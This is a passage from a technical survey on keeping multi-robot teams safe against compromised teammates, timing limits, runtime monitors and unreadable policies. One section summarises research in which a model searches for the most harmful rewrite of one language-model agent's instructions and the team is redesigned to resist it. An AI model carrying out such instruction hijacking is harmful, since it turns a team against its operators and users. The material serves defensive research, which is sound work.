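
A second such move would raise the probability to 80%. If B instead stays behind the line the first time, the probability falls from 10% to 4.7%. Driving on is then worth about 0.48, so A can go.

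Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, train teams to act on such beliefs. In a Bayesian game, chance secretly gives each player a type, here loyal or hostile, at the start. An attacker controls the hostile member's actions for the whole episode, while the loyal members have only their own observations to go on. They look for a policy that maximises

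E[min V_θ(s)], with θ drawn from p(θ | H).

Here θ indicates which members are hostile, H is the history an agent has observed, and V_θ(s) is the team's expected future reward from state s. The minimum is over everything the hostile member could do.

The solution is called an ex interim robust Markov perfect Bayesian equilibrium. "Ex interim" means that agents act on the beliefs they hold after observing one another. An ex ante equilibrium uses only the prior, like the version of A that waits for everyone. Li and colleagues prove that both equilibria exist when there are finitely many agents, states, observations and actions, although agents may have to randomise. They also prove that the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante policy in the long run. That proof relies on beliefs converging to the truth, which can't happen unless hostile and loyal members behave differently.

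Li and colleagues' algorithm, EIR-MAPPO, gives each agent a network that estimates from its history which teammates are hostile. The network can't apply Bayes' rule directly during operation because that requires knowing the other agents' policies. Instead, it learns from training episodes labelled with which agents were hostile. The agent's policy takes the network's estimate as an extra input. The attacker learns faster than the team, so the team always trains against a nearly worst-case attacker for its current policy. Li and colleagues prove that this process converges to the equilibrium under certain assumptions.

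They tested the algorithm in three environments: a small game in which agents must choose matching or different actions depending on the state, a foraging task with four agents on a 12-by-12 grid, and a StarCraft battle of four units against three. As in the 2019 experiments, they froze each trained team and then trained a new attacker against it, with each member in turn as the traitor. EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest reward possible under attack in all three environments. It did as well as a version that received the true types, and without an attack it matched ordinary MAPPO. When they added random actions, noisy observations and attackers trained against other methods, its average reward was about 6% higher than the alternatives' in the first two environments and 25% higher in StarCraft.

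Beliefs helped the loyal units in the StarCraft games. Without beliefs, two damaged units sometimes mistook the traitor's advance for help and retreated, which left a third unit exposed. When the loyal units had beliefs, they kept firing at the same enemy and protected their weakest members.

This is better evidence than a test against a fixed list of attacks, because each attacker had the chance to find the finished team's weaknesses. But every test had at most one traitor, and that traitor did not change during an episode. The prior is also hard to choose. Fujimoto and colleagues argue that training for such settings must specify which adversaries may join the team and how varied they are, and few warehouse operators would have the data to do so.

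A hostile B can also exploit A's belief by waiting until a collision would do the most damage. If B stays behind the line in five straight encounters, A's estimate of the probability that B is hostile falls to about 0.2%, whether B is loyal or hostile.

### What good behaviour cannot prove

Sun and Wang, whose paper appeared in August 2026, work without any prior. They call their model of secretly overwritten plans a Byzantine team decision process. If the team had a correct model of the environment and the identities of the compromised members, it could find the best plan by working backwards from the last step:

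V_h(s) = maxₐ minᵤ E[r + V_{h+1}(s′)].

V_h(s) is the reward that the team can guarantee from step h onwards in state s, a is the planned joint action, and u is what the compromised members do instead of their part of a. The reward r and next state s′ result from the executed action. In practice, the team does not know the model or which members are compromised, and must learn over K episodes.

Sun and Wang measure this learning by its regret, the total shortfall compared with the best policy. Let W(π) be the expected reward of policy π in one episode under the most harmful overwrites, and let v* be the highest value of W that any policy can achieve. If the team uses policy πₖ in episode k and its expected reward under the attacker's actual behaviour is mₖ, then

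security regret = Σₖ (v* − W(πₖ)) and return regret = Σₖ (v* − mₖ).

Suppose the best policy guarantees a reward of 8 and the team's current policy guarantees only 3. If the attacker does little and the team earns 8, the return regret for that episode is 0 but the security regret is 5. The difference between the two regrets, mₖ − W(πₖ), is the response gap, which measures how much more harm the attacker could have done. The team can't observe this gap.

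Sun and Wang prove that no learning method can always overcome this problem by collecting more episodes. To see why, suppose A and B deliver crates together, and A chooses the left or right gate in each episode. A delivery is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. B is compromised, and A has proof of this. In one warehouse, B can ruin deliveries only at the left gate, and in a second, only at the right gate. One gate is safe in each warehouse, so v* is 1 in both.

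B lets every delivery succeed in both warehouses, so the return regret is zero. But the security regret grows by 1 each time A uses the vulnerable gate. A observes exactly the same things in both warehouses, so it can't learn which gate is safe, and it chooses each gate with the same probabilities in both. Each gate is vulnerable in exactly one warehouse, so the expected security regrets for the two warehouses add up to K over K deliveries. In at least one warehouse, the expected regret is therefore at least K/2, which is 500 after 1,000 deliveries.

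Past good behaviour therefore cannot guarantee that a team is safe against an attacker who held back. A longer record doesn't help, and the theorem holds even when the team knows which member is compromised.

The positive result is a learning method with

expected security regret ≤ Õ(H²S√(AK)) + E[D_K],

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of joint actions and D_K the total response gap over K episodes. The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithms. If the attacker always does its worst, D_K is zero and the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero as K grows. Roughly speaking, four times as many episodes halve the bound on that average. An attacker that strikes as hard as it can thus gives the team what it needs to learn a defence, while a patient one gives it nothing.

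The method predicts the rewards and next states that each policy would produce, without identifying who is compromised or what they did. It keeps the worst-case models that still fit the evidence and chooses its next policy by weighing expected performance against how much the policy would reveal. The main term is smaller by a factor of √S than in a direct adaptation of earlier work by Appel and Kosoy, where S is the number of states. With 100 states, that is a factor of 10.

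The bound is still far from practical use. For 10 steps, 20 states and two robots with five actions each, the full formula improves on the trivial limit of HK only after about 2.4 trillion episodes. Real learning may be much faster, since such formulas cover the worst case. The method also needs a single central policy that chooses everyone's actions based on the full current state, part of which shelves would hide. The number of states must also be finite and small, but three robots that can each be in 100 places have a million combinations of positions. In every episode, the method must solve a planning problem for which no efficient algorithm is known.

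A team can avoid the impossibility result only by using information from outside its record. One source is a simulator in which engineers freeze the policy and train an attacker against it, as Gleave and colleagues did. If the simulator is accurate and the attacker cuts the reward to 3, the policy cannot guarantee more than 3. A failed attack proves much less, because a better attacker may exist. Physical limits can provide a guarantee. For example, if B's motor is too weak to tip the load, the team does not need to know whether B would try.

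### Teams of language-model agents

Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *MaMa*, study the same threat in teams of language-model agents, which divide up jobs such as travel planning and act through software tools. One model designs the team's members, tools and lines of communication. A second model searches for the most harmful way to rewrite one member's instructions, and the first then revises the team to withstand the strongest attacks found. A judge model rated safety from 1 to 5. In four test environments, teams with two common safeguards scored 4.3 to 4.9 without an attack but only 1.5 to 3.2 under attack. The redesigned teams scored 3.8 to 4.6 under attack, with little or no loss in the quality of their work, and most remained safe with up to three hostile members. When the attacker had to cause a specific harmful action, its success rate in travel planning fell from 56% to 17%.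 The redesigned teams often require one agent to request an action, another to draft it and a third to approve it. This works because software can hold a payment or a message until someone has reviewed it, whereas robot A cannot review B's wheel movements before they happen. The scores depend on how well the second model searched, so a stronger attacker could still find a weakness that it missed.

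## Making safety checks fast enough for small onboard computers

When robot A brakes for a worker, it acts on an old measurement. Suppose robot C's lidar scans ten times a second, so its latest scan can be 0.1 seconds old. C's message takes 0.05 seconds to reach A, A computes for 0.02 seconds, and A's brakes respond 0.03 seconds later. The total delay is up to 0.2 seconds, so at 2 metres per second A can travel 0.4 metres before it starts to slow down.

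A has to add this distance to its safety margin. With a total delay T, the braking barrier becomes

h = distance − 2 − v²/(2b) − vT,

where v is A's speed and b its maximum braking rate. With b = 1 metre per second squared, A must react when a standing worker is 4.4 metres away instead of 4. If the worker walks towards A at 1.5 metres per second, the delay costs another 0.3 metres. Two robots that drive towards each other at 2 metres per second lose 0.8 metres between them. A can also compensate by driving more slowly. If it has only 2 metres in which to stop, the delay lowers its highest safe speed from 2 to 1.81 metres per second.

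A faster processor shortens only the computation time, which is often not the largest part of the delay. In *Safety-Aware Perception for Autonomous Collision Avoidance in Dynamic Environments* (2024), a small Crazyflie drone ran a barrier filter and a camera-pointing routine on its own microcontroller. The two took 0.37 milliseconds on average, but the camera supplied only seven or eight frames a second. At 2 metres per second, a drone would move less than a millimetre during the computation and up to 29 centimetres between frames.

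### A filter that needs no solver

A barrier filter with a single constraint can do without optimisation software, because its quadratic program has a closed-form solution. Write the barrier condition as a·u ≥ c, where a = ∇h(x)·g(x) and c = −αh(x) − ∇h(x)·f(x). If the proposed action satisfies the condition, the filter keeps it. Otherwise, the nearest permitted action lies straight across the boundary, in the direction of a, so

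u = u_prop + a · max(0, c − a·u_prop)/‖a‖².

In the earlier example, robots A and B are 3 metres apart, each has a proposed speed of 1 metre per second, and their speeds may total at most 1 metre per second. This gives a = (−1, −1), c = −1 and a·u_prop = −2. The correction is (−1, −1) × (−1 + 2)/2 = (−0.5, −0.5), which reduces each robot's speed to 0.5 metres per second, as before.

The formula ignores limits on the action. Suppose the robots can't reverse, the margin is 0.1 metres, and the proposed speeds are 1 metre per second for A and 0.2 for B. The formula gives 0.45 for A and −0.35 for B. Because B can't reverse, its speed is then set to zero, which leaves a closing speed of 0.45, above the permitted 0.1. A quadratic program that includes the limits gives the correct speeds, 0.1 for A and 0 for B.

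Several obstacles normally mean several constraints. Harms, Jacquet and Alexis (2025), in *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions*, merge them into one, because large numbers of constraints can be too slow for small onboard computers. Misyats, Harms and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Safe Reactive Navigation for Multirotors Systems using Control Barrier Functions*, built such a filter into PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. In its basic form, the merged barrier is

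h = −(1/κ) ln Σᵢ exp(−κhᵢ),

a smooth value that never exceeds the smallest hᵢ. It makes the filter more cautious when many obstacles are equally close. With κ = 10 and 100 readings that all show a margin of 1, the merged margin is only 0.54.

Merging can also hide a conflict. If B is ahead of A and C is equally far behind, the two directions cancel, so a is zero. The closed-form filter then leaves the proposed action unchanged, no matter how small the margin is.

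### What makes the computation grow

On Misyats and colleagues' flight computer, the closed-form filter took 0.05 milliseconds with 25 obstacles and 0.4 with 200, so its computing time rises in proportion to the number of obstacles. A predictive planner's computing time also depends on its horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead. In *AccelMPC*, Grillo and Plancher (2026) found that this time rose roughly in proportion to the horizon for three solvers designed for this kind of problem. Branching adds computation faster, because the number of cases doubles with each hidden region that could be empty or occupied. A planner that prepares for every combination of ten such regions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases.

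A central controller that plans for several robots together must solve one problem with more variables. *Code Generation and Conic Constraints for Model-Predictive Control on Microcontrollers with Conic-TinyMPC* (Mahajan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) notes that the main step of a common solver takes time proportional to the cube of the number of variables. At that rate, a joint plan for ten robots takes 1,000 times as long as a plan for one. The paper's solver computes and stores part of the calculation in advance, which reduces the cube to a square, but a joint plan would still take 100 times as long as a plan for one. Ten separate plans take ten times as long in total, and each robot can compute its own.

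Solving a pursuit game in advance saves time during operation, but the robot must store the solution in memory. A grid of one million points covering two robots' relative position and heading takes up 4 megabytes at four bytes per point, which is four times the permanent storage of the Crazyflie's microcontroller.

A neural network's computing time hardly varies if its input has a fixed size, so HJB-GNN, the learned navigation policy of Wang and colleagues, considers only a set number of the nearest agents and obstacles. It is hard to prove that such a network is safe. According to *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025), engineers can encode the network and the system's dynamics as a logical formula or search the states systematically for violations. The paper's own method checks only a short way ahead while the system is running, which avoids verification in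 advance but adds work to every update.

| Method | Computation in operation | Memory | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-form filter | One pass over the neighbours | A few numbers per neighbour | The barrier condition, if the robot can carry out the result |
| Quadratic program | Repeated steps, more when several limits bind | Grows with the constraints | The barrier condition within the action limits, if a solution exists and arrives in time |
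| Predictive planner | Grows with horizon and branches | Grows with horizon and branches | Safety along the plan, and afterwards if the plan ends in a safe state |
| Precomputed value function | A table lookup | Exponential in the number of variables | Worst-case safety in the modelled game, apart from grid error |
| Neural network | A nearly fixed number of operations | The network's weights | Nothing without separate verification |

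All the guarantees also require an accurate model. According to Garg and colleagues, filters have guarantees in both theory and practice, while learned barriers have them only in theory. A filter loses this advantage if it misses its deadline.

### Measured performance on small drones

A Crazyflie quadrotor weighs about 27 grams. Its microcontroller runs at 168 megahertz, with 192 kilobytes of working memory and 1 megabyte of permanent storage. Some tests avoid these limits. *GCBF+* (2024) left the Crazyflies' onboard software unchanged and sent commands by radio. *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (2024) used a 2.58-kilogram quadrotor with a much more powerful NVIDIA computer on board.

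Mahajan and colleagues ran a predictive safety filter onboard the Crazyflie drone. When they commanded the drone to swing 1.2 metres to either side, the filter made it stop and hover at the limit of 0.6 metres. Memory mattered as much as speed. In a benchmark on a similar chip with 128 kilobytes of working memory, OSQP, a standard solver, ran out of memory at a horizon of 32 steps, while their solver handled 100.

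Other systems add hardware. *Tiny Learning-Based MPC for Multirotors* (2024) mounted a 600-megahertz microcontroller on a Crazyflie and split the work between a slow task that updated the learned model ten times a second and a fast task that solved the control problem. Its controller tracked 17% better on average than the next-best predictive controller. *NMPCM* (2025) used a nonlinear model on a similar chip with 512 kilobytes of working memory, and tracked commands better than a conventional controller.

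Grillo and Plancher added a 6-gram board to a Crazyflie drone. The board carries an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one calculation. When the solver plans ten steps ahead, the drone's own microcontroller can complete only two iterations in a millisecond, too few to settle on an answer when limits restrict the plan. The FPGA completes 22 to 24 in the same time. Their drone followed a figure of eight and avoided boxes that two people moved through its path.

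| Implementation | Computer on the drone | Updates per second | Work per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety-Aware Perception for Autonomous Collision Avoidance in Dynamic Environments* | Crazyflie's microcontroller | 500 | 0.37 ms on average |
| Mahajan and colleagues | Crazyflie's microcontroller | 50 | At most 20 iterations, 20-step horizon |
| *Tiny Learning-Based MPC for Multirotors* | Added 600 MHz microcontroller | 100 | Model updates at 10 per second |
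| Grillo and Plancher | Added FPGA | 1,000 | 9 iterations, 27-step horizon (test with fixed limits) |
| Misyats and colleagues | Combined flight computer | 100 | 2 ms on average for the full quadratic program |

These results show that control can run on very small computers, but perception is further behind. Grillo and Plancher's drone received the boxes' positions from a motion-capture system, and the drone with the slow camera relied on an outside computer to recognise obstacles. Misyats and colleagues did everything on board with a depth sensor. When an operator tried to steer their drone into obstacles in a hallway, the filter steered it around them and stopped it in front of a wall. The barrier value briefly fell below zero a few times, partly because obstacles came into view suddenly. None of the experiments in the table tested a team of drones that had to avoid one another.

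### When the answer comes too late

A solver's average time is a poor guide to whether it will meet its deadlines, because many solvers take longest when several limits bind, which is often when safety is at stake. In *On Real-Time Feasibility of High-Rate MPC*, Wikner, Arnström and Axehill (2026) ran a predictive controller on a Crazyflie 500 times a second, which allowed 2 milliseconds per update. Timing the solver on about 1.2 million random states missed the slowest cases, so they divided the states into regions in which the solver takes the same steps and timed one state from each.

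For states like those in a test flight, the longest computation time was 1.375 milliseconds. Over a wider range, some states took more than 2 milliseconds. With more aggressive settings, the controller missed deadlines during a real descent, and the drone sank below its target height. The analysis is useful for rejecting a design before flight, but it isn't a full proof because it relaxes some assumptions about the processor and doesn't account for rounding errors.

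Stopping the solver when time runs out meets the deadline, but the action it returns may be unsafe. In Mahajan and colleagues' simulated rocket landing, the ECOS solver respected the limits when it had one second. With 20 milliseconds it violated them badly, and with 2 it returned no answer. Their own solver kept violations near zero with 10 milliseconds, but not with 2.

Repeating the last action is generally no better. If A's and B's filters stopped just after choosing 0.5 metres per second for each robot, and both robots kept those speeds, they would use up their 1-metre margin in one second. Following the rest of an old plan is safer if that plan ends with the robot stopped, as in OA-MPC.

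A solver can also finish on time but find no permitted action. When this happened in simulated drone swarms, *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) used the move that violated the constraints least. This fallback does not guarantee safety in crowded swarms, but drones overlapped in only 5 of 21,088 runs, each time after the filter had repeatedly found no safe move. Four of those five runs involved traffic jams in swarms of 150 or 300 drones.

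### Runtime assurance

The Simplex architecture is designed to keep a robot safe when its main controller responds late or incorrectly. A large, unverified controller normally drives the robot, and a small monitor hands control to a simple, verified controller before the robot reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. *GURU* (2026) traces the design to work by Sha in 2001 and describes its later use in aircraft and spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the verified controller can be much more limited than the large one. For a warehouse robot, a verified controller that only brakes may be enough.

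In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) put both controllers on one chip. A hypervisor, software that divides a computer into separate parts, isolated the neural network from the motors. In one experiment, the network balanced a pendulum. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checked whether the simple controller could still recover the pendulum and whether the network had delivered a fresh output. A missed deadline therefore triggered the same switch to the simple controller as a dangerous state did. The network regained control only when the pendulum was well inside the recoverable region, to avoid rapid switching between the controllers.

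Calculating how close the pendulum was to instability took less than half a microsecond. Getting the network's output, including communication, took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, within the 4-millisecond limit. To save computation, Nesti and colleagues had the monitor check only the current state. A strict guarantee would require checking the predicted next state, because one bad action could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region.

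Another test used a rover whose monitor capped its speed near obstacles using lidar. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the rover issued a stop command within its 100-millisecond cycle. It still needed some distance to brake after the command.

A lost message calls for a similar timeout. Suppose B reports its position ten times a second and can drive at 2 metres per second. After three lost messages, its last report can be almost 0.4 seconds old, so B could be up to 0.8 metres from the reported position. A should expand the region where B could be to cover that distance, and brake when no other safe action remains. C's report that an aisle is empty must expire too, because a worker could walk 0.6 metres into the aisle in the same time.

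In a team, a robot that brakes after a missed deadline can endanger the one behind it. MAMPS uses a central computer to handle this problem. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a distributed version of Simplex, in which every agent has its own monitor, and notes that designers must then consider interactions between the controllers as well as individual decisions. Identical monitors can also share a fault. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where engineers use different designs to guard against this.

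### How long to let the policy run

The backup filters described earlier follow the same principle, but they differ in how often they interrupt the policy. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares backup CBFs and model predictive shielding with a third method, gatekeeper. Shielding checks only whether the backup would still work after one more step of the policy. Gatekeeper tries many times for switching to the backup and chooses the latest safe one.

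Suppose A leaves a side bay for a loading bay 4 seconds away, and a truck will drive through the aisle after 6 seconds. The backup policy is to return to the side bay, or to stay put once A is in the loading bay. After 3 seconds, A would need another 3 to return, so shielding blocks any further step forward and sends it back. Gatekeeper lets A continue because it finds that A can reach the loading bay in one more second and safely switch to the backup policy there.

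Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the policy's action in every state where shielding does, because the switching times it can choose include one step. It also accepts the action inside the region of states where a backup CBF leaves it unchanged, though not necessarily on the region's boundary. They tested the filters in two simulations, with five trials of each. In one, a robot shared a narrow hallway with a faster obstacle, and in the other, a car drove on a highway. The table shows how much of the time each filter left the policy in control and its average computing time per update.

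| Filter | Hallway: policy in control | Hallway: reached goal | Hallway: time | Highway: policy in control | Highway: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 10.3 ms | 60.8% | 27.9 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.3 ms | 67.5% | 2.6 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.9 ms | 100% | 3.6 ms |
| Gatekeeper, parallel checks | 87.5% | Yes | 1.3 ms | 100% | 3.0 ms |

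Running the checks in parallel removes most of the extra time they take, but a single-core microcontroller can't do this. It can instead search for a safe switching time less often, because gatekeeper stores the last one it found and counts down from it. If the next search is late, the robot can follow the policy until that time runs out and then switch to the backup.

This reserve is reliable only if the prediction behind it is accurate. Gatekeeper has to predict the robot and everything around it while the policy runs and during the backup manoeuvre that follows. In the hallway test, that could cover up to 10 + 12 = 22 seconds. With a short horizon or a coarse choice of switching times, gatekeeper behaves much like shielding. Its advantage over shielding is likely to be smaller at a blind crossing, because the regions that might hold a hidden agent keep growing over the predicted period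 and rule out many of the later switches.

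## Making safety decisions readable to people

When robot A stops at a crossing that looks empty, the shift supervisor has to decide whether to wait, move something or call an engineer. A's filter may have reacted to a hidden region behind the shelves, a false warning or a missed deadline, and the supervisor cannot tell which by watching the robot.

The meaning of "readable" depends on the reader. A regulator needs transparency about a system's assumptions, so that an inspector can, for example, compare the assumed top walking speed with how fast people walk on the site. An engineer fixing a fault needs interpretability, to trace how an output arose from its inputs. A supervisor usually has time only for an explanation, a short account of a decision the robot has already made. An investigator reconstructing a collision needs all three and the raw sensor data, because a plausible explanation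 can be wrong.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that trains a decision tree to imitate an agent's policy, then uses a language model to explain the agent's behaviour based on the tree. The explanation can be wrong if the tree differs from the policy or if the language model misreads the tree.

### What a filter can record

A safety filter already calculates most of what a useful record needs. Suppose again that A and B approach each other head-on, 3 metres apart, and must stay 2 metres apart. With α = 1, the filter could save this:

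| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Rule that limited the action | A and B at least 2 metres apart |
| Agent that caused it | B, seen by A's own lidar 0.1 seconds ago |
| Margin | 1 metre |
| Permitted closing speed | 1 metre per second |
| Proposed speeds | A 1, B 1 metre per second |
| Executed speeds | A 0.5, B 0.5 metres per second |

At a blind corner, the second entry would give a patch of floor and an assumed walking speed, so the supervisor could see why A stopped with nobody in view. If several rules limit the action at once, the correction is a sum with one part for each rule, so the record can show how much each neighbour contributed. A merged barrier's margin may not match any real obstacle, so the filter should also save the separate margins. Logic shields can produce similar records, since the shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues already identifies which agents' actions it changes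 so that it can penalise those agents.

The record doesn't show why the policy proposed 1 metre per second. The policy may have predicted that B would turn off, or it may have learned in training to rely on the filter to brake in time. An engineer would want to correct that reliance, but the record is the same in both cases. The record also contains any false data that the filter received, so it should include the source and age of each measurement.

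### Turning a team's policies into decision trees

To make the policy itself readable, engineers can train a decision tree to imitate it. A tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "Is B closer than 4 metres?", that ends in an action. The standard procedure is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018. Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, describe its steps:

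1. Run the current tree in a simulator and save the situations it meets. In the first round, the original neural network runs instead.
2. Draw training examples from everything saved so far, favouring situations in which a wrong action would cost most.
3. Label each example with the action the network would take.
4. Train a new tree on these examples.

After many rounds, the procedure keeps the tree that does best in fresh trials. The tree itself has to run in the simulator because its small mistakes lead to situations the network would never have reached.

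The weight in step 2 is the expected reward of the network's own action minus that of the worst action. Suppose going is worth 10 and waiting is worth 9 at an empty crossing, so the weight is 1. If B is in the crossing, waiting is still worth 9 but going is worth −10, so the weight is 19 and the tree trains on this situation 19 times as often.

VIPER was designed for one agent. MAVIPER, from 2022, trains a team's decision trees jointly, which is slow. Chen and colleagues' HYDRAVIPER bases the training weights on the average value to the whole team, so that all the trees are trained on the same critical moments, and then trains each tree separately. Each tree reaches an action after at most four yes-or-no tests, so it has at most 16 endpoints and fits on a page.

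| Task and measure | Neural networks | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents cover three targets (penalty, lower is better) | 122.7 | 144.4 | 144.5 |
| Two agents defend a target (reward, higher is better) | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Three traffic lights in Cologne (queue, lower is better) | 18.9 | 25.9 | 16.7 |
| Seven traffic lights in Ingolstadt (queue, lower is better) | 23.0 | 24.3 | 19.8 |

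For the first task, HYDRAVIPER took under four minutes and MAVIPER took almost six hours. The small trees controlled traffic lights at least as well as the networks did. But when agents had to move around one another without colliding, the penalty rose by 18%. This was the largest loss, and it occurred in the task most like a warehouse.

### Checking the trees

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) uses much larger trees. Five simulated drones exchange learned messages while they search for three targets on a 20-by-20 grid. Each drone's tree has about 1,800 tests, up to 15 in a row, and picks the same action as the network it imitates 97.9% of the time. Trees of the same depth that used only the raw observations agreed 78.2% of the time. The difference came from features the researchers designed by hand,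 such as the distance to the nearest target.

They then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in systems with random behaviour. The drone team met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five for safety. Its calculated probability of a collision was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. The two requirements it failed were for how often it found all three targets and how clearly it divided up roles. The check took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven.

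The tree's low collision probability does not prove that the original networks are safe. Farooq and Iqbal's worst-case bound for the networks adds the rate at which they disagree with the tree, for each of the 200 steps, to the tree's collision probability. This gives 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1. They therefore simulated the networks in 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2%, which is good statistical evidence of the networks' safety under the simulated conditions.

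The calculation for the trees also contains estimates. PRISM examines two drones at a time and represents the others with a statistical model. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that this causes an error of up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points for the 21 pairs in a team of seven. They write that the total stays well below the 1% limit, but 1.68 is above it. With five drones, which form ten pairs, errors of that size would raise the estimate from 0.3% to 1.1%. The results also assume that the drones start in random positions, so they don't cover positions chosen by an adversary.

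A decision tree with 1,800 tests is too large to take in at once, but an engineer can follow the 15 or fewer tests behind a single action. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors extract the 8 to 15 tests that lead to collision-prone actions. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) instead cuts a large tree down in stages, so that a reader can see how it becomes a small one. However, limiting a tree's size can reduce its agreement with the network, which fell to 91.2% when Farooq and Iqbal allowed only ten tests in a row.

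It also matters whether the tree or the network controls the robot. If the network controls it and the tree only explains the network's decisions, a disagreement rate of 2.1% at ten decisions a second means a wrong explanation about every five seconds. Chen and colleagues avoid this by letting the trees control the agents, and accept any resulting loss of performance.

### A number for who gives way

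People who watch two robots meet may care less about how each policy works than about which robot will yield. Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, express this as a number. They define an agent's responsibility as its willingness to depart from the action it wants in order to keep everyone safe. Their model is the usual barrier filter with a weight γ for each agent. Apart from two small stabilising terms, A and B would solve

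minimise γ_A(v_A − 1)² + γ_B(v_B − 1)² subject to v_A + v_B ≤ 1,

where the weights add up to 1. A high weight makes it costly for an agent to change its action, so a *smaller* number means more responsibility. With γ_A = 0.2 and γ_B = 0.8, A slows to 0.2 metres per second and B only to 0.8. A therefore does 80% of the slowing.

To learn the weights from recorded traffic, a program starts with trial values, solves the filter, compares the result with what the drivers did and adjusts the values. The weights it finds also depend on the speed each driver is assumed to have wanted. For example, if a recording shows A at 0.2 and B at 0.8 metres per second and both wanted to drive at 1, then A did 80% of the slowing and γ_A is 0.2. If A wanted only 0.6, it gave up 0.4 and B gave up 0.2, so A did 67% of the slowing and γ_A is one third.

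The researchers tested the method on people swapping lanes in a driving simulator. The model learned that the slower car usually yields to the faster one. When the cars started side by side at equal speed, sometimes one driver yielded and sometimes the other. For these cases, the model assigned both drivers equal responsibility in every position, an average that may not describe any actual encounter.

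Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, learn a probability distribution over how cars share responsibility, which can represent that either car may yield. They used five minutes of traffic at a real intersection and considered up to six cars at a time. Since responsibility can't be measured directly, they checked how well the learned allocations predicted the cars' positions over the next second. The version they examined most closely had an average error of 0.21 metres, compared with 0.14 metres for a network that predicted the drivers' actions directly and 0.41 metres when assuming that all drivers did what they wanted.

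However, accurate predictions don't show that the responsibility values are meaningful. Of the five versions tested, the two with the smallest average error gave every car the same responsibility in every scene. Most cars in the data drove at a nearly constant speed, so a model could predict their motion well without learning which cars yield.

Operators could also misread the numbers. In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023), a positive number means more responsibility and zero means an equal share, which is the reverse of the later convention. The numbers also describe who gave way in the data, not who should have, so a robot that learned from the lane-swapping drivers might learn that driving faster entitles it to priority.

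### Proving that a learned barrier is valid

A regulator can rely on a neural barrier function without understanding it if someone has proved it valid. DGPPO and GCBF+ don't include such a proof. The proof must show that the network's output h is negative in every unsafe state, and that wherever h is zero or more, the robot has a permitted action that satisfies the barrier condition. Testing a million states isn't enough, because the condition could fail in a state that wasn't tested.

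*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) verifies a neural network barrier by dividing the states into small regions (triangles if the state has two variables). For each region, the program calculates linear bounds on the network's output, its slope and the robot's motion. These bounds limit the margin by which the barrier condition holds, which must not be negative. Suppose they show only that the margin is at least −0.2. The region might still satisfy the condition, because the bounds are loose, so the program cuts it in half. If the margin is then at least 0.1 in one half and 0.3 in the other, both pass. If the bounds instead prove a violation, the barrier is invalid.

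The method fully verified the barriers in all six test problems, taking between 1.7 seconds and 36 minutes. The slowest problem required about three million regions. An older solver took more than ten minutes on the problem that this method verified in 1.7 seconds. However, each problem involved a single system, and every extra robot adds several variables.

The result holds only for the states that the researchers divided up, and only if the equations of motion and the limits on the robot's actions are correct. It proves that a safe action exists but doesn't guarantee that the policy will choose it, so the robot still needs a filter.

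Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, check teams one agent at a time. Agent i has its own barrier hᵢ, which depends on its own state and its neighbours', and must satisfy

dhᵢ/dt ≥ Σⱼ μᵢⱼhⱼ.

The sum runs over the agent and its neighbours, and the neighbours' coefficients are never negative. If hᵢ reaches zero while the neighbours are safe, the right-hand side is zero or more, so hᵢ can't fall further. When a verification program finds a state that breaks the condition, the researchers add it and 20 slightly altered copies to the training data, retrain the networks and check again. They applied the method to simulated teams of four robots and to a lead vehicle with three followers.

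The proof includes a margin for errors in the learned model of the robots' motion. This margin is based on the largest error at a grid of test points, but errors between the points could be larger. The proof also assumes that every neighbour runs its verified controller, so it doesn't cover a compromised B.

Zhou and colleagues want to verify a small team once and reuse the result for a larger one. Their theorem allows reuse when the robots in the new team move in the same way and have matching neighbours. But as stated, it pairs each robot in the new team with a *different* robot in the verified team, so it doesn't cover a new team that is larger than the verified one.

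### Does readability make a team safer?

Readable policies can help engineers find faults. None of the tests in Farooq and Iqbal's trees referred to a drone's assigned role, which explained why the drones divided their roles poorly. A missing input like this is hard to spot in a network's weights.

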